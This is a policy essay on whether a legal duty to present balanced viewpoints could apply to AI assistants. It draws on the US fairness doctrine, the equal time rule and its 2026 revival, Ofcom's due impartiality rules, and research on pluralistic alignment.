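# Would a legal duty to present several viewpoints work for AI assistants? Evidence from broadcasting quotas and balance rules

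## What a rule requiring balanced AI answers would ask for

A viewpoint mandate is a legal duty on a provider to present more than one view on contested questions. Radio and television stations in many democracies have worked under one for decades. Their record is the longest-running evidence of what might happen if a government put the same duty on AI assistants, which people now ask about news, politics and much else.

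*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" as an illustration, with three defensible positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access. The same question can show what the duty would change. An assistant could argue only for broad expansion, citing safety and clean air. It could set out all three positions with the main reason for each, so that the user also hears about disabled residents who depend on a car and shopkeepers who fear losing trade. Or it could decline to answer because local politics is a matter of opinion, and refer the user to the council's website.

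A rule requiring balanced answers would make AI assistants present several viewpoints on contested questions. If the rule applied only when an assistant discusses such a question, the assistant could comply by refusing to discuss it, and the user would learn less than from a one-sided answer. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when providers drop a contested subject because covering it creates a duty or a legal risk. A law could oblige assistants to answer, but then someone would have to decide which questions they must answer.

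### Duties, counts and quotas

Broadcast law has used three main kinds of rule. Under a balance duty, a regulator judges whether coverage as a whole is fair to opposing views, without using a fixed number. Under a speaking-time count, the regulator adds up the minutes each political camp gets on air and compares the totals with a target. Under an output quota, a station must devote a fixed share or number of hours of its output to a required kind of content, such as songs in French or educational programmes for children. Quotas have mostly not covered opinions, so they are not strictly viewpoint mandates, but they are still useful evidence of how stations and audiences respond when the law fixes the amount of something the station would rather not air.

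A general duty of balance may still need numbers once somebody contests it. Moldova's 2006 broadcasting code required a station that gave airtime to one party to treat the others in a balanced way. A television channel called NIT lost its licence under that code in 2012 for favouring the Communist party. In *NIT S.R.L. v. the Republic of Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights noted that the code did not require equal airtime, and that offering the other side a chance to comment could have been enough. Yet the regulator's evidence against NIT came from five days of monitoring its main news bulletin, partly with a stopwatch.

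Broadcasting rules are hard to apply to an AI assistant because a station puts out one schedule that anybody can record, whereas an assistant writes a separate answer for each user. "Coverage as a whole" could mean each answer or all the answers added together, and an assistant could meet the second standard while failing the first. Wu and Bodhwani describe a goal called distributional pluralism, in which a model's answers match the shares of opinion in some population. In their made-up example, half the public wants car-free streets expanded broadly, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change. An assistant could argue for the first position to half its users, the exemptions to 30% and the status quo to the rest. Its combined output would then match public opinion exactly, even though each user had heard only one view.

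Most people who ask for balanced answers have in mind something closer to Overton pluralism, in which an AI answer sets out the range of reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that a society treats as acceptable to discuss. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines an Overton-pluralistic set of responses as one that contains every potentially reasonable answer in that window, and allows a single response to qualify if it combines them all. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) relays the suggestion that ordinary training already leads this way, because longer chatbot answers typically share a few perspectives, but the definition requires all the reasonable ones. Researchers have also studied this goal the least. Only four of the 29 works that met Wu and Bodhwani's strictest criteria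 dealt with Overton pluralism.

"Reasonable" is the most important word in that definition. A rule without it leads to false balance, which means presenting a poorly supported claim as the equal of a well-supported one. For example, an answer that gives half its length to the idea that smoking is harmless covers more views but misinforms the reader. Including the word means that somebody has to decide, for each question, which views are reasonable.

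Steerable pluralism, by contrast, is a system's ability to answer from a given perspective when the user asks for it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a user tells the model to give priority to people with limited mobility, and the test is whether the answer follows that priority faithfully. A strict mandate would interfere with requests like this, or with those from somebody preparing for a debate who wants the best case for one side. A lawmaker would presumably exempt such requests, but the exemption could leave the rule with little effect. *Reflections and New Directions* counts personalisation as a kind of steerable pluralism, and an assistant that remembers a user's politics could treat every one-sided answer as something the user had asked for. Much of the rule's effect would therefore depend on whether a remembered preference counts as a request.

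### One channel with many voices, or many channels

A country can secure a range of views through internal pluralism, where one channel or assistant presents several views, or external pluralism, where views are spread across competing channels or assistants that may each lean one way. *Safeguarding media pluralism in the online environment* (Brogi and Albanesi, 2026), a background study for the Council of Europe, traces the internal kind to public service broadcasting. It traces the external kind to the opening of the market to private stations, when governments began to worry about a few owners controlling everything.

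The European Court of Human Rights said that lively competition between channels can make up for a lack of balance within one of them, but that the mere existence of several channels is not enough. It did not require any one model. Nearly all of the 34 European states it surveyed require public broadcasters to observe political pluralism. Twenty states and regions extend this duty to private stations, while fifteen do not.

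The classic American argument for making television stations, but not newspapers, carry several views is scarcity. Radio signals on the same frequency interfere with each other, so the government has to license a few speakers and exclude the rest. In its 1969 *Red Lion* decision, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of 100 people wanting licences when there are only 10 frequencies. On this argument, the ten who get a licence hold it partly on behalf of the others, so the state may make them carry views they would have left out. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American broadcasting regulator, still reasons this way. In a May 2026 notice, it told stations that they owe a public duty because the government picked them and excluded everyone else, and contrasted them with newspapers and online streamers, which need no such licence (FCC 2026). Macmillan's *Two Pivotal Court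 Cases*, a textbook page, recounts how the Supreme Court refused in 1974 to make the *Miami Herald* print a candidate's reply to a hostile editorial.

Not everybody accepts the argument even for broadcasting. ITIF's *Comments to FCC Regarding Statutory Equal Opportunities Requirements* (2026), from a Washington think tank on technology policy, point to the millions of channels now open to political candidates. They add a historical objection that seems to me the sharper one

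When the First Amendment took effect in 1791, a typical American could get one or two newspapers, and Congress never required those papers to give space to every candidate.

The licence version of the scarcity argument is that frequencies are limited, so governments must license some companies and exclude others. It does not apply to AI assistants, which use no frequencies. A version about attention might. In a column for CEPR, a European network of economic researchers, Cagé and fellow economists accept that people can now find a virtually infinite number of opinions, but argue that audiences in practice encounter only a few sources, which a small number of conglomerates control. Brogi and Albanesi make a similar case about generative AI. They argue that scarcity has changed form and that the new gatekeepers are a handful of technology companies.

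ITIF's point about 1791 counts against the attention version, since readers with two newspapers also had few sources. Defenders of that version need another difference between an assistant and a newspaper, and the most promising is visibility. A newspaper's readers all see the same front page and can argue about its slant, whereas an assistant's answers are private and vary from user to user. External pluralism also depends on people using more than one source, and someone who puts every question to the same assistant gets no benefit from its rivals. However, the dissenting judges in the European Court of Human Rights case complained that the majority wrote as if oblivious to two decades of change in the media, and anyone who borrows broadcast rules for AI has to answer the same complaint.

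### What the duty would protect

Supporters can argue that a viewpoint mandate for AI protects epistemic autonomy, a person's ability to form beliefs by their own reasoning, with access to the relevant reasons and without hidden steering. Philosophers disagree about how much independence epistemic autonomy should involve. Matheson and Lougheed's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on the subject, quotes Elizabeth Fricker's description of a person who "takes no one else's word for anything". Fricker thinks this ideal has no real value for creatures like us, because anyone who lived by it would be paranoid or would know very little. Matheson raises the same worry in *Why Think for Yourself?*, arguing that for nearly any question, someone else is better placed to find the answer.

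Thomas Scanlon's account, which Matheson and Lougheed also discuss, is less demanding. An autonomous person may rely on the judgment of others if she has her own reasons to think it is likely to be correct and weighs it against contrary evidence. Applied to chatbots, this account would let a person trust the assistant if she has some grounds for doing so and contrary evidence can reach her.

Hidden steering damages autonomy in that sense. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on AI systems with humanlike manners, describes "stealth influence", in which framing, ordering and warmth of tone move a user who never notices any pressure. A mandate would address the crudest kind, a one-sided answer that passes for neutral, but it would do less about tone. An answer on car-free streets could include all three positions and still open with the favoured one, praise it warmly, and describe its opponents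 as people worried about parking.

A mandate could help most with missing reasons, which are a simpler problem and can occur without bad intent. If nobody tells a user that a city can exempt disabled drivers, she cannot weigh that option, however carefully she thinks.

The opposite danger is that officials manage what people hear. Suppose a regulator's guidance lists three positions on car-free streets. A fourth, letting cars in and charging them by the hour, would then drop out of the answers although nobody had refuted it. Readers can see when an answer gives only one side, but they would have little reason to suspect that a three-part answer leaves something out.

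Philosophers use the term "epistemic paternalism" for controlling the evidence other people see in order to bring them closer to the truth. As Matheson and Lougheed explain, Alvin Goldman defended it with the example of a trial, where the judge keeps prejudicial material from the jury so that the verdict is more likely to be right. His argument assumes that there is a truth to reach and that the selection helps people reach it. An official could perhaps argue this about vaccine safety, but there a duty to present several views risks false balance. The same argument is much harder to make about car-free streets, where people disagree partly over what matters, and a mandate is meant for questions of that kind.

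Scanlon's theory adds an objection that would apply even to a well-chosen list of views. In MIT OpenCourseWare's summary, a legitimate government is one whose authority citizens can accept while still seeing themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe. A law that requires companies to include other views but lets them choose which ones fits this idea better than a law that names the views, though it also gives companies more room to choose weak opposing views. A mandate could thus reduce hidden steering and missing reasons while adding official management, and the extent of each effect would depend heavily on who picks the views.

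### Four questions for every case

Arguments of this sort can only go so far without evidence, and the same four questions apply to each broadcasting rule.

Checking whether the required content appeared can be difficult. American stations must keep public lists of the local issues they covered and the programmes that covered them, and in its 2026 notice the FCC reminded them that a single word does not count as a description of an issue.

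**Did providers game the rule?** Providers game a rule when they follow its wording but defeat its purpose. For example, an assistant could add a weak sentence about "other views" to the end of a one-sided answer.

Audience avoidance means people switching away from required content to something they prefer. Television viewers do this by changing the channel. A chatbot user can tell the assistant to leave out opposing views, or switch to a competing assistant that never includes them.

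**Could the regulator enforce the rule fairly and in time?** Moldova's regulator warned the channel NIT about its election coverage in May 2007. It imposed eleven more sanctions for breaches of the balance rules between 2009 and 2011, and revoked the licence in April 2012. The courts quashed three of the eleven sanctions on procedural grounds. Ten of the eleven came after the Communists had lost power, while NIT supported the opposition. This could suggest political bias, but six of the regulator's nine members had taken their seats before the change of government, and the Strasbourg court found no political motive. The process took almost five years from the first warning, and AI companies replace their main models several times in such a period.

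## The American fairness doctrine, 1949 to 1987

For 38 years, an FCC policy called the fairness doctrine held American radio and television stations to a balance duty much like the one people now propose for AI assistants. Every station had to cover controversial issues that mattered to its community and offer a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views on them. The FCC judged a station's programming as a whole, so a station could air a one-sided talk on Monday and let the other side answer on Thursday.

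On paper, stations could not avoid the duty of balance by staying silent, because they also had to cover controversial issues. But the FCC gave them wide discretion over which issues to cover and how, so the coverage requirement was always the weaker half of the doctrine.

Before the fairness doctrine, the FCC barred stations from editorialising. Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Chilling the Internet?*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, trace the ban to a 1939 dispute over WAAB, a Boston station whose owner broadcast fierce right-wing attacks on President Roosevelt. A rival company applied for the station's licence. The FCC rejected the application, but the owner kept the licence only by promising to stop editorialising, and the ruling barred other stations from editorialising too. In 1949 the FCC reversed itself and wanted stations to air opinions, provided they aired opposing ones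 as well. It based this on the public's right to hear, and denied that any individual had a right to broadcast his own views. In the 1960s it also required stations to offer reply time to the target of a personal attack, and to give time for opposing views free of charge if nobody would pay.

### From a viewer's letter to a ruling

The FCC did not monitor stations for fairness. It waited for complaints, and Rowan (1984), in *Broadcast Fairness*, follows one of them all the way through. (The Media Institute, a non-profit group that defends the freedom of broadcast news, paid for the book.)

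On 22 September 1979 CBS showed a ten-minute item on motorcycle safety. Its speakers included a therapist who wished motorcycles could be banned and an engineer who thought anyone riding without a helmet was a fool. Four days later Ed Armstrong, an officer of the motorcyclists' organisation Abate, wrote to the producer asking for a rebuttal. CBS replied in November that the item was accurate and objective, and in December it passed his letter to a programme of viewers' comments.

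Armstrong complained to the FCC in January 1980. He had to prove that compulsory helmets were a controversial issue, so he sent in press cuttings, testimony to state legislatures and letters of support. In July he turned down an offer to tape a 45-second reply that CBS might not use. The FCC asked CBS for its side in September 1980, almost a year after the broadcast. CBS's lawyers answered that helmets were only a sub-issue of motorcycle safety, that nobody was debating the matter vigorously, and that the item had given 30 seconds to a speaker for helmets and 15 to one against. In April 1981 the FCC ruled that it could not call CBS's position unreasonable, and closed the case.

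Armstrong's real objection was that CBS had matched a weak speaker against a slick one. The FCC refused to judge the quality of speakers because that would have meant editing the programme. It counted the seconds each side received instead, so a station could meet the standard and still choose a poor advocate for the side it disliked.

Most complaints ended much earlier. FCC staff filed about half of all letters without a reply. They sent about half of the rest a five-page form listing what a complainant had to show: the station, the date and time, the issue, why it was controversial, what view the station had aired, whether the station had offered time for a reply, and the grounds for believing it had not aired other views elsewhere in its schedule. The last was the hardest to show, because the duty covered the whole schedule and the FCC expected complainants to be regular viewers or listeners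 who could speak to all of it. Nobody could meet such a requirement for an AI assistant, since no user sees the answers it gives to other people.

Even a complainant who knew the station's schedule could lose because the issue did not count as controversial. The FCC accepted stations' judgments that neither husband beating nor monopoly in the grain and beef industries was controversial.

Rowan's figures show how few complaints got through:

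| Fiscal year | Fairness complaints | Stations asked to reply | Rulings against stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 to 1976 | 49,801 | about 4 in every 1,000 | about 1 in every 1,000 |
| 1980 | 10,301 | 28 | 6 |
| 1981 | 5,932 | not given | 3 |

These totals overstate the number of serious complaints, because 80 to 90 percent of complaints were telephone calls. An election year brought perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 letters, and six adverse rulings would be well under one percent even of the letters. The three rulings of 1981 all concerned stations that had failed to name a sponsor properly, so the FCC upheld no complaint that year on grounds of imbalance alone.

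The FCC deliberately made it hard to file a fairness complaint. "Of course we make it tough," said Milton Gross, the official in charge of enforcement. The agency reasoned that stations would turn to bland programming if they had to answer every complaint, so it kept enforcement weak to limit the rule's chilling effect.

Penalties were also light, usually a letter of admonition in the station's file. The FCC never revoked a licence solely for breaches of the doctrine, although such breaches were part of the case against WXUR, a conservative religious station in Pennsylvania that lost its licence in 1970.

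Stations nonetheless behaved as if the stakes were high. A lawyer for their trade association told Rowan's researchers that "the broadcaster's perception is that his license is at risk" in any fairness dispute. In spring 1980 KKHI, a San Francisco radio station, ran 135 advertisements for a ballot measure to repeal rent control and apparently nothing against it. Opponents complained, and the FCC wrote to the station on 9 May. By 28 May, without the FCC having to punish it, KKHI had given the opponents 42 free advertisements and was airing two local critics of the measure. Rowan concludes that the doctrine worked mostly informally, through stations giving in to groups that asked for airtime, and that the rulings are a poor guide to its influence.

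### Red Lion and the Miami Herald

The case that settled the doctrine's legality began with a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania. In November 1964 it broadcast a 15-minute talk by the evangelist Billy James Hargis, who spent two minutes attacking the journalist Fred Cook. Cook had just published a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential candidate. When Cook asked for free time to reply, the station's owner offered to sell him 15 minutes for $7.50, the price Hargis had paid. The FCC ordered the station to give him the time free. In 1969 the Supreme Court accepted the scarcity argument and upheld the order by eight votes to none.

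Broadcasters had warned the Court that a duty to give away airtime would make them drop controversial subjects. The justices agreed that this would defeat the purpose of the doctrine, but they accepted the FCC's assurance that the danger was speculative. If experience showed that the doctrine reduced the volume and quality of coverage, they wrote, "there will be time enough to reconsider the constitutional implications."

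Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Court struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right to reply to attacks in newspapers. It reasoned that editors facing such a law "might well conclude that the safe course is to avoid controversy." The Court had doubted that a right of reply would silence stations, and neither decision depended on measurements of what editors had done. The FCC pointed out in its *Fairness Report* (1985) that the worry might apply even more strongly to stations, since they have a fixed amount of time to fill. Any American viewpoint mandate for AI would have to account for both rulings.

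### Complaints as a political weapon

The justices did not know in 1969 that Cook had had help from the Democratic National Committee. Hazlett and Sosa give this account, relying on a 1975 book by Fred Friendly. In the early 1960s, a committee set up and funded by the Democrats demanded free reply time whenever a station carried a conservative programme attacking President Kennedy's nuclear test ban treaty. After the Senate ratified the treaty, the party used the same method for other legislation and the 1964 election. It paid for staff to monitor right-wing radio and handed out a kit on how to demand time under the doctrine.

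By November 1964 the campaign had sent stations 1,035 letters and obtained 1,678 hours of free airtime. The party had also ordered 50,000 copies of Cook's book in advance to make sure it was published. The party's monitors heard Hargis's attack and told Cook about it.

Bill Ruder, an assistant secretary of commerce under Kennedy, later said the aim was to make challenges to right-wing broadcasters "so costly to them that they would be inhibited" from carrying on. Martin Firestone, a consultant to the Democratic Party, predicted that small stations would find the programmes a burden and drop them. Most of the small stations that carried Billy James Hargis's programme did drop it.

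Hazlett and Sosa oppose the doctrine, but the words quoted are the participants' own and leave little doubt about their intent. The effect was more mixed than the two economists suggest. Those 1,678 hours went out largely on stations whose listeners had been hearing only one side, so they served the doctrine's purpose. The harm came when stations decided that the cheapest way to comply was to drop the original programme. A rule can therefore increase the number of viewpoints on air at first and reduce it later, and a count of replies would miss the change.

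The Nixon administration used the same tools against the television networks. Charles Colson, a White House aide, telephoned the head of CBS about once a month, and the Republican National Committee brought a fairness complaint against the network. The FCC upheld the complaint, but a federal appeals court overturned the ruling. In 1973 CBS dropped its practice of analysing presidential speeches as soon as they ended, though its chairman denied that pressure had anything to do with it. These events are weaker evidence about the doctrine itself, because the administration also threatened the networks with licence challenges and new regulation. Allies of the president challenged the licences of the *Washington Post*'s Florida television stations during the same years.

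A dispute in California is a cleaner example because no president was involved. Drinks companies planned advertisements against a ballot measure on recycling glass bottles. Supporters of the measure wired 500 stations and demanded that any station running the advertisements give them twice as much airtime for free. Two-thirds of the stations then refused the advertisements, so the public heard less from the measure's opponents without hearing more from its supporters.

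### The FCC changes its mind

The FCC opened an inquiry into the doctrine in 1984 and published the results in August 1985, after receiving formal comments from more than a hundred parties and hearing two days of oral argument. It concluded that the public by then had enough sources of information without the doctrine, and that the doctrine inhibited the coverage it was meant to promote. The commission reasoned that because airing a controversial view exposed a station to demands for replies, stations had a reason to air only as much controversy as the doctrine required.

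Much of the evidence came from broadcasters. Dan Rather, the CBS anchorman, recalled that when he was a young reporter at a newspaper-owned radio station in Houston, the newspaper's journalists never worried about the FCC, while the radio newsroom discussed how the agency might react to a particular report. The testimony is plausible and specific, but broadcasters stood to gain from repeal, and the FCC's chairman, Mark Fowler, had already argued in print for leaving broadcasting to the market.

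The FCC left the doctrine in force for two more years because it was unsure whether Congress had written it into statute in 1959. It abolished the doctrine in August 1987, and Congress tried and failed to restore it by law. An appeals court upheld the repeal on policy grounds without deciding whether the doctrine was constitutional (Lyons 2026, *Resurrecting the Equal Time Rule*), so the *Red Lion* ruling still stands.

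### What radio did after repeal

In *Red Lion*, the Supreme Court had said that experience could reopen the question, and repeal provided new evidence. If the doctrine had been suppressing talk about public affairs, there should have been more of it after 1987. Hazlett and Sosa tested this with the *Broadcasting & Cable Yearbook*, an industry directory that listed the principal formats of American radio stations, meaning those a station broadcast for more than 20 hours a week. A station could have more than one. They sorted the formats from 1975 to 1995 into five groups: music, information (news, talk, news/talk and public affairs), religious, foreign-language and mixed.

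| Share of formats | 1975 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| AM, information | 4.29% | 27.60% |
| AM, music | 90.8% | 51.7% |
| FM, information | 4.64% | 7.39% |
| FM, music | 89.8% | 79.6% |

Nearly all the AM increase came after repeal. The information share grew by 20.89 percentage points between 1987 and 1995, so it must have been about 6.7% in 1987, after rising by less than two and a half points in the previous twelve years. The directory listed 215 AM information formats in 1975 and 1,563 in 1995. Of those listed in 1995, 854 were news/talk, a label that did not exist before 1990.

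*Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997), an article by the economists Hazlett and Sosa in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, describes the doctrine as a tax on controversial speech. They argue that stations broadcast less opinion because each broadcast of an opinion carried some risk of having to give away airtime. Their statistical tests covered only AM stations, because the directory they used had changed how it reported FM formats. The tests showed a significant break in 1987, when the doctrine ended, but little effect from an earlier deregulation in 1981. Until 1981, the FCC had expected AM stations to give 8% of their time to programming other than entertainment, and FM stations 6%. This suggests that lifting a mild output quota changed little, while lifting the balance duty changed a lot.

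A rival explanation is that music was moving from AM to FM anyway. FM sounds better, its stations doubled in number over the period while AM's grew by 11%, and it overtook AM in listening in 1979. AM owners therefore needed programming that FM did not do better. The directory supports this explanation, because AM formats that the doctrine hardly touched also grew quickly. Sports formats went from none to 325, and Spanish-language formats from 62 to 286.

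Hazlett and Sosa reasonably point to the timing. If losing music had been enough to cause the shift, AM should have turned to talk soon after 1979, but it did so only after 1987. They think repeal let AM stations exploit an advantage in talk that they already had. FM stations provide a rough check, because repeal freed them too, but their information share rose by less than three points in twenty years. Repeal therefore seems to have mattered mainly for stations that already had a reason to give up music.

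Satellite distribution is harder to rule out, and Hazlett and Sosa do not discuss it in *Chilling the Internet?*. By the late 1980s a small station could fill hours of its day with a national talk show delivered by satellite instead of hiring its own hosts. Rush Limbaugh's show went national in August 1988, a year after repeal. Annual data cannot separate the effects of two changes that came so close together, and the two may have depended on each other. Under the doctrine, a station that carried three hours of conservative comment every weekday would have faced constant demands for replies, so repeal probably made such shows easier to sell.

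The most serious limitation is that format counts record how many stations specialise in talk, not how many views each station airs. If 854 stations carried the same handful of hosts, the directory would still list 854 talk stations. The count would also stay the same if a music station cancelled its weekly half-hour debate in 1988. In *Red Lion*, the Supreme Court had asked about both the volume and the quality of coverage. Hazlett and Sosa provide good evidence that volume rose on AM after the duty ended, and that the duty had helped hold it down. Their data cannot show whether individual listeners heard more sides of an argument, or how one-sided talk affected their opinions.

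### What defenders said

The economic case for the doctrine was that without it stations would provide too little discussion of public issues, because everybody benefits from a well-informed public but no station can charge for that benefit. When the FCC was deregulating radio, the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Organization for Women argued that the agency should consider what the public needed, not just what it wanted. A boom in talk radio does not refute that argument, because it shows only that some listeners wanted talk.

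Defenders could also point to cases where the doctrine put opposing views on the air. KERO, a television station in Bakersfield, California, had broadcast a programme on energy three times when a viewer pointed out that it favoured nuclear power and that Mobil Oil had paid for it. The station promptly scheduled 90 minutes of anti-nuclear opinion and invited the viewer to take part. This seems to have harmed no one. Henry Geller, a former general counsel of the FCC, noted that a station that had acted unreasonably but in good faith was not fined and only had to broadcast more speech. However, the agency said in its 1985 report that the burden of providing replies could be substantial.

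The general manager of WLBT in Jackson, Mississippi, went on air to urge white viewers to help keep the first black student out of the state university, and the station refused to carry local programmes about integration. After two rounds of litigation by the United Church of Christ and others, a federal court ordered the licence revoked, against the FCC's wishes. The decision rested on the general requirement to serve the public interest and on racial discrimination, so it supports the doctrine only indirectly. But the case shows that competition between stations could fail a large part of a city's population for years.

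Support for the doctrine did not follow party lines. Those who protested against its repeal in 1987 included the Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP, Mobil Oil and the conservative commentator Pat Buchanan. Geller, who had pursued content rules at the FCC, came to believe instead that only competition worked.

The defenders' strongest facts are hard to reconcile. If the FCC almost never enforced the doctrine, stations had little to fear from it, but it can't have given listeners much protection either. If it worked because stations feared it anyway, as the KKHI case suggests, then anyone who wanted a programme off the air could exploit that fear.

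The law professor Eugene Volokh makes a related objection in *"Viewpoint Diversity" Requirements as a New Fairness Doctrine*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He distinguishes rules that require neutrality between viewpoints, such as the duty to treat all candidates for an office alike, from rules that require diversity of viewpoints. He argues that a diversity rule, unlike a neutrality rule, requires someone to decide which opinions deserve a hearing, because no station has time for them all. Officials end up protecting mainstream views over unusual ones, and gain a way to press broadcasters to drop views they dislike. Volokh is criticizing the federal government's recent attempt to make university funding conditional on viewpoint diversity, which he expects to fail in the same ways. His argument applies less fully to an AI assistant, which has room for more views than a station,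 but somebody would still have to decide which views are reasonable.

### The equal time rule and its revival in 2026

The equal time rule, Volokh's example of a neutral rule, is still in force. Under this part of the Communications Act, a station that lets one legally qualified candidate use its airtime must offer the same opportunity to every other candidate for that office. People often confuse the rule with the fairness doctrine, but it applies only to candidates and involves no judgment about issues or balance. The repeal of the fairness doctrine in 1987 did not affect it.

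The equal-time rule has needed exceptions. In 1959 a Chicago station filmed the mayor welcoming a foreign diplomat, and the FCC awarded equal time to Lar Daly, a perennial candidate who campaigned in an Uncle Sam costume. Congress responded by exempting genuine news programmes, including news interviews. The FCC later extended the exemption to chat shows like *Donahue*, *The Howard Stern Show* and the interviews on *The Tonight Show*.

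When broadcasters could not count on an exemption, the equal time rule could lead them to keep every candidate off the air. During California's 2003 election to replace its governor, a late-night comedy programme prepared a sketch about two of the 135 candidates. According to its host, Craig Kilborn, network lawyers cancelled it ten minutes before the show because they feared owing time to the other 133. The rule can work smoothly when there are only two main candidates. Terry and Ugland (2026) point out in *Unequal Enforcement of the Equal Time Rule* that NBC gave Donald Trump time in 2024 after Kamala Harris had appeared on *Saturday Night Live*.

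Brendan Carr, whom Trump made FCC chairman in 2025, revived the rule by narrowing the exemption. In January 2026 the agency's Media Bureau told television stations that it would no longer presume that daytime and late-night talk shows qualified as news interviews. *FCC Seeks Comment on Whether ABC's The View Qualifies* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes the test the Bureau stressed, under which an interview loses the exemption if it appears "on a program that is motivated by partisan purposes". The notice did not change the statute, but it made each show's treatment depend on the agency's view of the producers' motives.

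Broadcasters reacted within weeks, mostly by dropping candidates. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that CBS had kept Stephen Colbert's interview with a Texas Senate candidate off the air, and the interview then drew 7.5 million views on YouTube. Fortune (2026) reported that Carr confirmed "an enforcement action" the same month over ABC's *The View*, a daytime talk show that candidates of all kinds had long visited.

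Tani (2026) reports in *'The View' throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* that the show hosted no candidate in a competitive race for that year's elections between Carr's announcement and early July. It turned down two Democratic candidates for Congress whom the mayor of New York had proposed, and its staff gave the inquiry as one reason. A source at the network gave another reason, that the show rarely books unelected local politicians. Sitting officeholders such as the vice president still appeared. Given the show's earlier habits, the inquiry is the more likely explanation for the overall lack of candidates, but one programme over five months is a small sample.

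ABC's parent company, Disney, asked the FCC in May to declare *The View* a genuine news interview programme, and ABC cited a 2002 FCC decision that had already done so. The FCC received more than 77,000 public comments, and *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'* (Noveck, 2026) quotes the network's claim that an "undeniable majority" took its side. Carr's defence, in *Republican senator's TV interview passes muster with FCC's Carr* (Baertlein, 2026), is that Congress wanted elections decided by voters, not by "media gatekeepers" who give some candidates more airtime than others.

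That Reuters story also shows how easily the equal time rule can miss its target. In September the FCC warned ABC about Jimmy Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas. Kimmel put the interview on YouTube instead, where his audience could still watch it. The rule does not cover YouTube, so Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, gained no right to an appearance. Two days later the Republican senator Ted Cruz appeared on ESPN, a cable channel that Disney also owns. Carr explained, correctly, that the law covers only broadcast stations and only candidates, and Cruz was not running that year.

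Terry and Ugland object to uneven enforcement, as their title indicates, and the January notice was addressed to television stations, not talk radio. Tani reports that some Republicans fear a later FCC could use the same reading of the rule against conservative radio hosts. Volokh says the rule's wording is neutral, but a neutrally worded rule can still let officials choose whom to investigate.

The courts have begun to examine that choice in a related dispute. The FCC had also ordered ABC's eight stations to apply early for licence renewal, a much more serious threat than a demand for airtime. On 25 November 2026 a federal judge in Washington halted the review. The judge found that it was probably retaliation for speech critical of the administration, and therefore a violation of the First Amendment, according to the Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Judge Halts FCC Review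 of ABC Licenses* (2026).

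## Due impartiality on British television and radio

Britain kept the kind of duty that the FCC abolished in 1987. Under the Communications Act 2003, television and radio stations, unlike newspapers, must treat news and political controversy with "due impartiality". Ofcom, the communications regulator, sets out the details in its Broadcasting Code and can fine stations that break it.

### What "due" adds

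Impartiality means not favouring one side over another. Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. Broadcasters therefore do not have to divide time equally or represent every argument. The impartiality required depends on the subject, the type of programme and channel, what the audience expects, and how clearly the broadcaster has signalled its approach. Viewers expect less impartiality from a historical drama than from a serious documentary about a current dispute. The duty also covers foreign politics, such as American presidential elections, though Ofcom may require less impartiality there.

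The earlier *Broadcasting Act 1990* contained a similar limit. Due impartiality did not require broadcasters to maintain "absolute neutrality on every issue" or to stand apart from basic democratic principles. A presenter can treat free elections as a good thing without finding somebody to argue against them.

News must be accurate and impartial on any topic, although Ofcom does not expect an alternative viewpoint in every story. Other programmes must be impartial only on political or industrial controversies and current public policy. Their presenters may give their own opinions if the programme, or a series it belongs to, adequately represents other views. On major controversies, broadcasters must include an appropriately wide range of significant views and give them due weight.

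Ofcom also bars the company that holds the licence, and anyone with editorial responsibility for the service, from expressing views on such matters on air. It found that GB News, a right-leaning news channel, broke this rule in 2023 by campaigning on one of its programmes to protect cash payments. A similar rule for AI would stop developers from using their assistants to promote their own views on, say, AI regulation. Officials could apply it without deciding which other views an answer should include.

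A British broadcaster can spread balance over several programmes, but under stricter conditions than the fairness doctrine imposed. The programmes must appear on the same service, deal with the same or related issues within an appropriate period, and aim at a similar audience. The broadcaster should normally say on air that the programmes are linked. Ofcom says it would probably not accept, for example, an 8 p.m. programme balanced only by one at 3 a.m.

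An assistant that argued for car-free streets to half its users and against them to the rest would fail this test, because users who received one answer could not choose to see the other. An assistant that argued one side and offered the opposing case in the same conversation might pass.

Ofcom also looks at how programmes treat opposing views, and presenters may not bring them in merely to dismiss them. In June 2023 a stand-in host on GB News interviewed Richard Tice, then leader of the right-wing party Reform UK, about immigration. According to Mediaite's *Media Watchdog Ofcom Rules Against GB News Over Immigration Segment*, Ofcom found that Tice faced too little challenge and that the programme dismissed the few other views it included. The FCC refused to make this kind of judgment in the motorcycle helmet case and counted seconds instead. Ofcom's approach makes the rules harder to game,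 but it requires officials to assess how well a presenter argued with a guest.

### Climate change and false balance

The geneticist Steve Jones reviewed the BBC's science coverage in 2011 for the BBC Trust, then the corporation's governing body. He thought the coverage was generally good, but that the BBC applied impartiality too rigidly and gave too much attention to marginal opinions, including on climate change. He mocked this by imagining a mathematician who says that two and two make four, an opponent who says five, and a presenter who concludes that the answer is somewhere in between.

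Under Ofcom's current guidance, broadcasters do not always have to present an opposing view that conflicts with established fact. To judge whether an issue is "broadly settled", they should consider whether scientists have established it, whether established political parties or significant scientific institutions still challenge it, and what independent reports for bodies such as Parliament have found. Ofcom's example of a settled issue is the scientific principles behind human-caused global warming. Neither agreement among a channel's audience nor a settled policy in Parliament settles an issue. A broadcaster can therefore treat human-caused warming as fact and still have to give balanced coverage of whether to tax petrol.

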